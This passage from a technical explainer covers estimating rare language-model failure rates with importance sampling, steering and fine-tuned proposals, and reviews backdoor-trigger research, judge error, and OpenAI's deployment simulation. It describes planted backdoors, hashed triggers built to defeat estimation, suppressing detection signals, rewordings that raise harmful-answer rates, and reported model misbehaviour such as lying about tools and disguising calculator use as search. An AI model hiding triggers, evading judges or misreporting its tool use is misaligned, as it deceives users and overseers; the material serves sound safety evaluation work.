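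The earlier figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B came from these 10,000 ordinary answers. The full results cover five models:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

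Sampling more answers can reverse a comparison between models. With few samples per request, the larger Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more of them.

Angell and colleagues also tested harmless questions that invite flattery or made-up answers, such as one about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. Steering was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped most with flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

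The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. A single harmful answer in 10,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so agreement with this estimate is weak evidence. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain count was zero, which removes the rarest failures from the comparison. For one request, they report a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which is far too low to check with 10,000 samples. The true probability could be much higher, because using too few draws usually gives an estimate that is too low. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording, and rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

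The method needs access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and some harmful answers to begin with, to tune the settings. Yang and colleagues give the last requirement as a reason for not using the method on failures with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, where finding even one example is the original problem again.

### Training a copy of the model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to fail more often. It uses LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. Training can shift the copy's behaviour in a different way after each possible prefix, which a single steering vector can do only to a limited extent.

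At first there are no failures for training to reward, so Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a score that the training program can calculate and differentiate even when an answer doesn't fail. If the failure is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the log-probability that the copy gives this token, averaged over positions. Raising this average makes the token more likely everywhere, including in answers where it never appeared.

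A separate yes-or-no check, not the surrogate, defines the failure, and the final estimate uses only that check and the exact weights. A surrogate that also favours some harmless answers only wastes samples, because the check gives those answers a value of zero.

A surrogate that misses part of the failure region is much more dangerous. Training then moves probability towards the failures the surrogate scores highly and may take it away from the others, which then almost never appear but have enormous weights when they do. A tilt aimed at only one of two dominating points has the same defect. Yang and colleagues therefore require the surrogate to be high across the whole failure region, and suggest basing it on a step that every version of the failure must include. If an agent has to gain extra permissions and then issue a delete command, a surrogate for the delete command covers every such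 failure, along with many failed attempts.

One small test of this used a copy of the model, trained to produce the word "connect", to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was lowest when the event was "connect" alone, and higher when other words also counted or when the event required additional words.

### Keeping the copy close to the original

Left to itself, training would concentrate on whichever failing answers are easiest to reach. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty, so that the copy maximises

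(average surrogate) − λ · KL(Q, P)

An exponential tilt maximises an expression of the same form, with a fixed score in place of the surrogate and the temperature in place of λ. Here the surrogate changes as the copy changes, so the result isn't an exact exponential tilt.

The divergence KL(Q, P) averages over answers from the copy. Yang and colleagues call it the reverse KL because the divergence in the sample-size rule averages over the original model's failures instead. They chose it because it can be measured from training batches. Its largest contributions come from answers that the copy produces too often, which are likely to appear in a batch. The largest contributions to the χ² term in the variance come from answers that the copy produces too rarely, so an estimate from a batch would usually be far too low.

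Comparing the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position gives feedback about every token that could have come next, even when the answer doesn't fail. The penalty limits how far the copy can concentrate on some failures, but it can't recover failures that the surrogate has missed.

The strength of the penalty, λ, changes during training. If λ is too small, the copy collapses onto a few answers, and if it is too large, failures stay rare. After each batch, the program calculates the effective sample size as a share of the batch. It raises λ if this share is below a target and lowers λ if it is above. Until 10% of the answers fail, the calculation uses every answer, with a target of 0.5%. After that, it uses only the failing ones, with a target of 10%. With batches of 128, the share in the early phase can't fall below 1/128, or 0.8%, which is already above the 0.5%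 target, so the rule can only lower λ.

### Checking probabilities of one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 combinations of model, answer length and event, with event probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁹. The models were GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 cases, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in the answer. Another 63 used a simple profanity classifier to define the event, and ten required three tokens to appear together.

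The model's next-token probabilities can verify a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is too small to check by counting how often the target token appears in sampled answers. For each ordinary answer, the researchers added up the token's probability at every position, stopping once the token appeared. If the token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, the answer contributes 10⁻⁹, even though the token never appeared. On average, this sum equals exactly the probability that the token appears at least once.

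With about a million ordinary answers, the reference value for Gemma-2's rarest token was 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of 1.3%. Importance sampling is unnecessary for events like this because the reference method is already accurate. But the reference method isn't available for most real failures, and Yang and colleagues withheld it from the methods they were testing, which used only whether the token had appeared.

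They also needed a measure of accuracy that a few extreme runs wouldn't dominate. An estimate a hundred times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 1. A method that nearly always underestimates can therefore look excellent until one huge weight appears. In one of their tests, the token with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement over naive sampling.

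Their alternative, the quantile log error, is the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the true value, taken at the 95th percentile of repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of runs are within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of zero has an infinite error under this measure but a finite loss under Parulekar and Liu's. The measure excludes the worst 5% of runs, so a low value doesn't guarantee a small variance.

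### Savings for rare and common events

Most of the reported savings are for estimating the failure rate p to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, a much looser standard than the 10% relative error used earlier. Naive sampling meets this looser standard with about 3/p samples, which leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures (the rule of three).

For GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in ten-token answers, the trained copy needed about 350 samples on average, compared with 87 million for naive sampling. With training included for a fairer comparison, the median saving in computing time was 5,670-fold across the 80 token tests with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

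Training costs the same whether the event is rare or common. For ten-token answers from GPT-2 it took 213 seconds on one graphics processor, long enough to generate about 46,000 ordinary answers. Dividing 3 by 46,000 gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, so for token events more common than that, naive sampling reaches the looser standard before training has finished. (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this cost by sampling only from the original model.)

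The tests with three tokens show both outcomes:

| Event in a ten-token answer | p | Naive samples | Samples from the trained copy | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.02 times |
| "the", "was", "village", in order | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
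| "the", "was", "and", any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8 times | 0.007 times |
| "the", "was", "village", any order | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 58 times | 0.6 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |

A saving below 1 means that the method took longer than naive sampling. These savings are much smaller than 5,670, partly because the events are less rare, so naive sampling takes less time, and partly because the events are harder for the copy to learn. The copy needed 4,096 samples for the last event in the table, over ten times as many as for single tokens that are about a hundred times rarer. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and the copy has to cover them all.

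Accuracy is still modest. With 128 samples from the trained copy, estimates for GPT-2's rarest tokens had an average quantile log error of 1.17, or a factor of about 15. The savings in samples shrink as the required accuracy rises, and Yang and colleagues' comparisons stop at an error factor of about three.

The savings remained large even for the longest answers tested, which had 50 tokens. But a gap of 0.02 nats per token adds up to only 1 nat over 50 tokens, so a copy with this flaw would do very well in these tests and still fail on an answer of 1,000 tokens, where the gap would be 20 nats.

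### The random walk on rare tokens

Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' random walk on five of the GPT-2 token events, using the token's average log-probability as the score. The walk used 128,000 answers per event, which by their estimate took 1.38 times as much computing time as their own method, including training.

| Token | Reference probability | Estimate from the trained copy | Estimate from the random walk |
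|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

For probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, the random walk never produced the token. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the walk moves, which is by replacing the end of an answer with a new ending sampled from the original model. Even after the walk has found a prefix that makes the token more likely, the token appears only if the original model samples it. A readability score doesn't have this problem, because it can rise a little with each new ending.

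The comparison doesn't show how well a tuned version would do. Yang and colleagues used the same ten tilt strengths for every event, and these were fairly weak, making "atten" only about six times as common as in ordinary answers. With the same increase, 128,000 answers would contain "iminary" 1.4 times on average, so finding none could easily be bad luck. To find the two rarest tokens, the tilt would have had to increase their frequency far more.

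All the events with verified probabilities near 10⁻⁹ are harmless fragments, such as "ActionCode" appearing in a story. Angell and colleagues tested harmful answers, but their reference values become unreliable at around 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues also deliberately chose events with informative surrogates. When the failure is a single token, the model outputs the probability of that token coming next at every step, but it outputs no such probability for an agent eventually deleting a production database.

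## What if no score leads towards the failure?

Tilting works well for option pricing because paths that nearly pay off can be used to find the ones that do. With a strike of 150, a share that ends at 149 pays nothing, but a slightly larger rise would make it pay, so an optimiser can search by price minus strike. This depends on the price changing smoothly with the random inputs. In the earlier example, raising the random number Z by 0.01 always raises the final share price by about 0.2%, and never makes it jump by 50%.

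In a language model, no score is guaranteed to lead towards the failure. A prompt one word away from causing a failure may produce completely ordinary outputs and internal activations.

### A failure with no near misses

Suppose every prompt is ten tokens long, and each token is equally likely to be any of eight. The model fails on only one of the 8¹⁰ possible prompts, called the trigger, so its failure rate is 8⁻¹⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

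A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess at a score. Suppose four of the eight tokens sound menacing, and the score counts the menacing tokens in a prompt. A tilt could then give each menacing token a probability of 3/16 and each of the others 1/16. If the trigger contains five menacing tokens, which is the average number, its probability under the proposal is (3/16)⁵ × (1/16)⁵, about a quarter of what it was before the tilt.

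| Score | Trigger's probability under the proposal | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original distribution) | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 110 billion |
| Menacing tokens, trigger contains five | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 450 billion |
| Menacing tokens, trigger contains seven | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 billion |
| Tokens that match the trigger | 0.35 | 190 |

The last row assumes a tilt that makes each token match with probability 0.9. The score used for that tilt would also let a tester find the trigger within 80 prompts by correcting one position at a time. Without that score, finding the trigger takes about half a billion prompts on average.

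Without information about the trigger, choosing a different proposal wouldn't help on average. The probabilities a proposal assigns to the 8¹⁰ prompts add up to 1, so if every prompt is equally likely to be the trigger, the trigger's average probability is 8⁻¹⁰ under any proposal.

Wu and Hilton give an extreme example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits, and changing one character of the text changes about half of the bits unpredictably. Suppose the model fails when the first 30 bits are all zero. Changing an input whose hash starts with 29 zeros produces an unrelated hash, which has the same one in 2³⁰ chance of failing as any other. A tilt by the number of leading zeros would be an excellent proposal if we could sample from it, but a random walk can't move towards the high-scoring inputs because they aren't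 near one another.

The failure rate is still easy to estimate without running the model. If the hashes behave like random bits, it is 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Among a trillion equally likely inputs, we would expect about 931 failures, give or take 30, so this estimate is accurate to within about 3%. In Wu and Hilton's version, the rare output is one specific full hash. Finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible, but by the same reasoning its probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

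Treating the hash's output as random would be a serious mistake if someone had planted the failure. An attacker could choose a password, store its hash, and build a system that misbehaves whenever the prompt's hash matches the stored value. The calculation would still give a failure rate of 10⁻⁷⁷, but the true rate would be the fraction of prompts that are the password.

### Planted triggers in language models

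Researchers study isolated failures by training backdoors into models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat a hateful sentence whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

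Failures are much easier to find when a partial match is enough to cause them. If any seven matching tokens out of ten were enough in our example, the failure rate would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, more than 40,000 times higher, and naive sampling would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within about 75,000 runs. Partial matches would also help guide a search towards a failure.

Once the whole trigger is present, the model's internal signals are strong. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and that the output becomes much more predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) that ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above an ordinary case more than 99% of the time. It adds that detecting the moment of misbehaviour and finding the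 trigger seem to be different problems. To find the trigger, a tilt needs a signal from prompts that don't yet contain it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues considered a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, even with their internal signals, so they relied on memorisation. Given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, the models often reproduced examples from the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The researchers then used the internal signals to choose among the leaked strings. This recovered working triggers from 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, the method depends on the model having memorised examples of the failure, so it wouldn't help with a failure that arose by accident.

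Meaningful triggers tend to produce more near misses than arbitrary strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then scored new prompts by how much the two models still differed. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. A tilt could use a score like this, but Haselhorst and colleagues found that nearby prompts give little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string or password.

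In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from a known bad response by computing which changes to the model's activations would make it more likely on ordinary prompts. They then compared those changes with a catalogue of interpretable features. For a model that refused to talk about fruit, the two top-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. The approach failed in more realistic cases, such as a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers had excluded arbitrary strings from the start.

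Someone who plants a trigger can also try to remove the near misses. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the organisers trained their models so that standard gradient searches wouldn't easily find the triggers. One of those searches was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Wu and Hilton adapted for their joint tilt. But when Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to suppress their signal, the backdoor worked much less reliably, firing on only 13% of trigger prompts at one of the strongest settings. They tried this on only one backdoor.

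A score can also measure the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal lies along a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents French, so a tilt towards "French-looking" activations there would miss it. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found some overlap in the same family of models, where many of the attention heads that process the trigger also help determine the output language in ordinary use.

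In a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find hidden triggers in three main models and an easier warm-up model. A contestant's write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the firm's results. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. It was easier to find because any mention of pi often set off the backdoor. Three people found the trigger for one of the main models, and nobody fully identified the other two.

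### Large effects of small rewordings

Failures that nobody planted can also depend heavily on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They asked for plain paraphrases, not jailbreaks, and then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version with their steered proposal. These are their results for two of the requests:

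| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| A | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| A | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| B | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| B | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

In the first row, the probability rises 300-million-fold. Some of this increase may be estimation error, since the original figure may be too low and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 ordinary answers to each version of 100 requests. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the most harmful rewordings. For Phi-4 the figures were 5% and 31%, and for Qwen 17% and 64%. So the large differences between wordings are real, though 100 answers can't confirm the smallest probabilities.

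If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 versions of request A, Phi-4's average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 1.5 × 10⁻³ divided by 26, or 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. That is more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording. So even a perfect estimate for one wording can be almost useless for estimating the failure rate for the request.

Jumps like these also make it harder to tilt the prompt, because a linear prediction from the gradient is unlikely to capture a 300-million-fold change. A run that misses the dangerous wordings then underestimates the failure rate.

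The Jane Street contestant found jumps caused by even smaller edits. One model wrote a login function that compared unencrypted passwords when a preliminary message gave the current year as 2025, and a safer one when the message gave 2026. Deleting the colon before "2025" also made the model write the safer version. This behavior wasn't the backdoor Jane Street had planted.

For request A, though, a tester could find the dangerous wording by trying 25 paraphrases, without any score. The probability of harm can itself serve as a score, because it varies by degrees from one wording to another. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to guide a search for jailbreaks, although each estimate takes hundreds of sampled answers.

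### A judge that errs more often than the model

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁷, and the automated judge that labels its answers wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000. If the judge catches every real failure, the measured rate is

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁵

which is about a hundred times too high. Drawing more samples narrows the error bar around the wrong number.

Subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate would fix this if we knew it precisely enough. To estimate p to within 10%, we would need to know the false-alarm rate to within 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of its value. That would take about a million false alarms, which means running the judge on 10¹¹ answers already known to be harmless. With a perfect judge, naive sampling would need only 10⁹ answers to estimate p to within 10%.

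People can check only the flagged answers, which is much less work than checking all of them. A billion ordinary answers would produce about 10,000 false alarms and 100 real failures, so reviewers would read about 10,100 answers. In an importance sampling estimate, the reviewers' verdict replaces the judge's for each flagged answer, and the weights stay the same. If there are too many flagged answers to read, reviewers should start with those that have the largest weights, since one false alarm with a very large weight can determine the whole estimate.

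A tilt can make the problem worse by favoring answers that the judge flags by mistake. Suppose the judge's false alarms are mostly refusals that repeat the harmful request. Because 99% of the flags are false, a tester who trains a proposal on flagged answers is training it almost entirely on refusals. The trained proposal might produce such refusals in 10% of its answers while leaving the rate of real failures at 10⁻⁷. A run of 10,000 draws would contain about 1,000 flagged answers and give an estimate of 10⁻⁵, with a calculated relative error of only 3%. Reviewers would correctly reject all 1,000, leaving an estimate of zero, because human review can't recover real failures that the proposal never produced.

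Similar things happen when the score is a formula. For example, Dorman and colleagues got the rhinoceros's very long name by tilting towards difficult text. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk in their flattery and hallucination tests by counting an answer only if a judge also rated it reasonably coherent. Wu and Hilton recommend defining a catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident. A stricter definition produces fewer false alarms but leaves out more real failures.

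Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody reads the answers that the judge passes. If the judge misses half of all real failures, the missed ones occur among the unflagged answers at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a reviewer would have to read about 20 million of those answers for each failure found. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect.

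A good proposal can help here because it makes missed failures common too. If a fifth of the proposal's answers are real failures and the judge misses half of them, about one unflagged answer in nine is a missed failure. A person could then read a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged answers and count each failure with its importance weight to estimate roughly how much the judge misses. But this works only if the proposal produces the kinds of failure that the judge misses, and a proposal trained on the judge's flags is unlikely to produce them.

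### Checking for a signal before trusting a tilt

Many failures do have informative partial signals, and the successful experiments depended on them. Examples are Wu and Hilton's target logit and the surrogate in Iterative Unalignment. Angell and colleagues calculated their steering direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in other datasets, yet it made harmful answers more likely across a whole benchmark. Many refusals therefore seem to share an internal mechanism that a tester can weaken. Dorman and colleagues add that when the property of interest takes a lot of computation, a correlated quantity that takes less can serve as the score.

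A simple way to test a score is to collect failures that people found without it, for example through red-teaming or user reports, and calculate each one's weight under the tilted proposal. The tilt helps with a failure only if its weight is below 1. In the ten-token example, the trigger with five menacing tokens has a weight of 4.2. If most known failures have small weights but a few have weights above 1, the proposal probably undersamples some kinds of failure.

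The tester can also start from a known failure and change it a little at a time, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with their triggers. If the score falls gradually, a search might be able to follow it back up to the failure. If the score drops to an ordinary level after a single change, the failure is isolated under that score.

Whether steering with the score changes the model's behavior is also worth checking. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of them didn't control the model's response. Steering with such a feature wouldn't make failures more common, even if it detects them well.

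The most direct test is to plant failures at a known rate and have someone else estimate the rate. Qin and colleagues ran a small blind test like this, but for finding a trigger. One researcher trained a model to respond oddly to astrology combined with prophetic language, and another, who knew only the response, worked out the trigger. Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge about their own backdoors.

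A score can pass all these tests and still miss a completely isolated failure. For such failures, the tester can only draw from the original distribution and apply the rule of three. After a million draws without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶, even if the tilted estimate is 10⁻⁹.

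## What if nobody knows the distribution of inputs?

A developer can estimate a failure rate by naive sampling with only examples of real use. Yesterday's conversations are already draws from the right distribution, so the developer doesn't need to know how likely each one was. Importance sampling over inputs weights each failing prompt x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is its probability in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability under the proposal distribution. The developer therefore needs P(x), or at least the ratio, and nobody can compute either for real prompts.

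Most experiments with tilted prompts avoid this problem by using artificial distributions. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, and Kim and colleagues made every version of a template equally likely. Eshra and colleagues' RareTrap method also generates prompts from an artificial distribution. They describe their results as reference measures, not estimates of how common a failure is in deployment.

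A tester could try to estimate the missing probabilities with a language model trained on logged prompts, but the model is least reliable for unusual prompts, which matter most. Another option is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real prompts and prompts from the proposal. If an ideal classifier gives a prompt probability D of being real, then P(x)/Q(x) = D/(1−D). But if a prompt is a million times more common under the proposal, D should be about 10⁻⁶, and a classifier that outputs 10⁻⁵ instead makes the weight ten times too large.

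### Small errors in the assumed distribution

Errors in the assumed distribution matter more as the failure gets rarer. Suppose a tester assumes that an input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, when its mean is really 0.5. The model fails if the input exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Failure rate if the mean is 0 | Failure rate if the mean is 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
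| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 31 |

In the earlier example with the average of 25 normal numbers, a mistake of only 0.1 in the mean of each number is enough to cause the twelvefold error. If the true mean is 0.1 instead of 0, the average shifts by half its standard deviation of 0.2. A tester who estimates the mean from 100 observations will be off by at least 0.1 about a third of the time. The tilted sampler would still report a relative error of 10% after 570 draws, because its error bar covers only the randomness of the sampling.

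With 10,000 observations, a typical error in the mean is 0.01, which changes the failure rate by only about 30%. But this assumes the distribution is normal. Suppose one input in a million comes from a different population, with mean 5. Half of those inputs exceed the threshold of 5, which nearly triples the failure rate. A sample of 100,000 real inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

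The effect of a missing tail depends on how failures happen. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies sums of independent terms whose distribution the tester knows only from data. A moderate amount of data is enough when the tails are light, but when they are heavy, the data usually don't include the single enormous term behind most large sums, so the estimate can miss almost all of the probability.

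In the earlier heavy-tailed example, each of 25 terms exceeded x with probability x⁻³, and their sum exceeded 1,000 with probability about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the tester has 10,000 observations of a single term, there is an 86% chance that all of them are below 40. In that case, 25 draws from the data can't add up to 1,000, so a simulation that uses them estimates the probability as zero. Bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by resampling the same data, also gives zero every time. Huang and colleagues found that the bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty for heavy tails, even when the number of observations was close to 1/p. Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory helped somewhat but could introduce its own bias. Language model failures that need one very strange ingredient in the prompt resemble the heavy-tailed case.

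A tester can bound the error if the true probability of every input is within a factor c of the assumed one. Then

p_true = Σ P_true(x) f(x) ≤ c · Σ P(x) f(x) = c·p

and, by the same argument, p_true is at least p/c. The bound has to hold only for failing inputs, but the tester doesn't know in advance which those are. For the shifted normal distribution, no finite c works for all inputs, because the ratio of the two densities is exp(0.5x − 0.125), which grows without limit.

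Weaker guarantees don't help much. If the two distributions disagree about the probability of any event by at most 0.001, the failure rates also differ by at most 0.001, which is no comfort when the estimate is 10⁻⁹. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derived bounds better suited to rare events. They use a family of divergences that can give extra weight to places where one distribution far exceeds the other. A simple bound of this type follows from Hölder's inequality. For any α > 1,

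p_true ≤ p^(1−1/α) · (average of [P_true(x)/P(x)]^α under P)^(1/α)

For the shifted normal and a threshold of 5, α = 11 gives a bound of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, close to the true 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. But most of the average in that bound comes from inputs around 5.5, which a sample of real use would almost never contain, so the tester has to assume how the tails of the two distributions compare.

A tester who has several plausible input distributions can use the same draws to estimate the failure rate under each one. The failing cases stay the same, and only the numerator of each weight changes. If the estimates vary widely, they depend mainly on the choice of distribution.

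### Replaying real conversations

A developer with logs can avoid modelling the inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do this with a method called deployment simulation. They pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic and compare the rates.

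The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the results. These are some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
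| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low.

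Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 rates of disallowed content that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, while the existing tests did so for 7. But the simulation did only about as well overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many rates barely changed. It did better than that assumption on the rates that did change, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 cases.

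The researchers also measured how much of the error came from using old conversations. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment and from its predecessor's. The change in inputs alone would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. The larger errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved in each.

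That is encouraging, but these behaviours are fairly common. The rarest of the 20 occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies, and a rate averaged over many kinds of prompt can be stable even if some rare prompts become a thousand times more common. The logs also leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

Outside testers don't have these logs. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations.

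Deployment simulation is naive sampling, so it can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest extending the method by replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias. This is importance sampling, and the weights are easy to calculate because they don't depend on how likely the text itself was. In a log of M conversations, each has probability 1/M, and the tester chooses the probability qᵢ of replaying conversation i, so its weight is 1/(M·qᵢ).

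Suppose a quick classifier flags 1% of the logged conversations, and these account for 90% of the failures. If the tester takes half of the replays from the flagged conversations, each flagged conversation has a weight of 0.02 and each of the others has a weight of 1.98. The tester then needs about 4.6 times fewer replays than with naive sampling. If the flagged conversations accounted for 99% of the failures, the tester would need 25 times fewer.

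However, this reduces only the number of replays and can't add prompts missing from the log. If a model always fails on one prompt in a billion and never on the others, a log of 100 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failing prompt. If every prompt instead has a tiny chance of causing a failure, a smaller log is enough, because the tester can tilt the model's answers to the logged prompts.

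### Fitted models of traffic and of users

Researchers who test self-driving software have for years estimated failure rates from fitted models of the world. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to imitate drivers in recordings of highway traffic. They simulated the software under test on a two-kilometre stretch of highway with five of these simulated drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time before a collision fell below a threshold.

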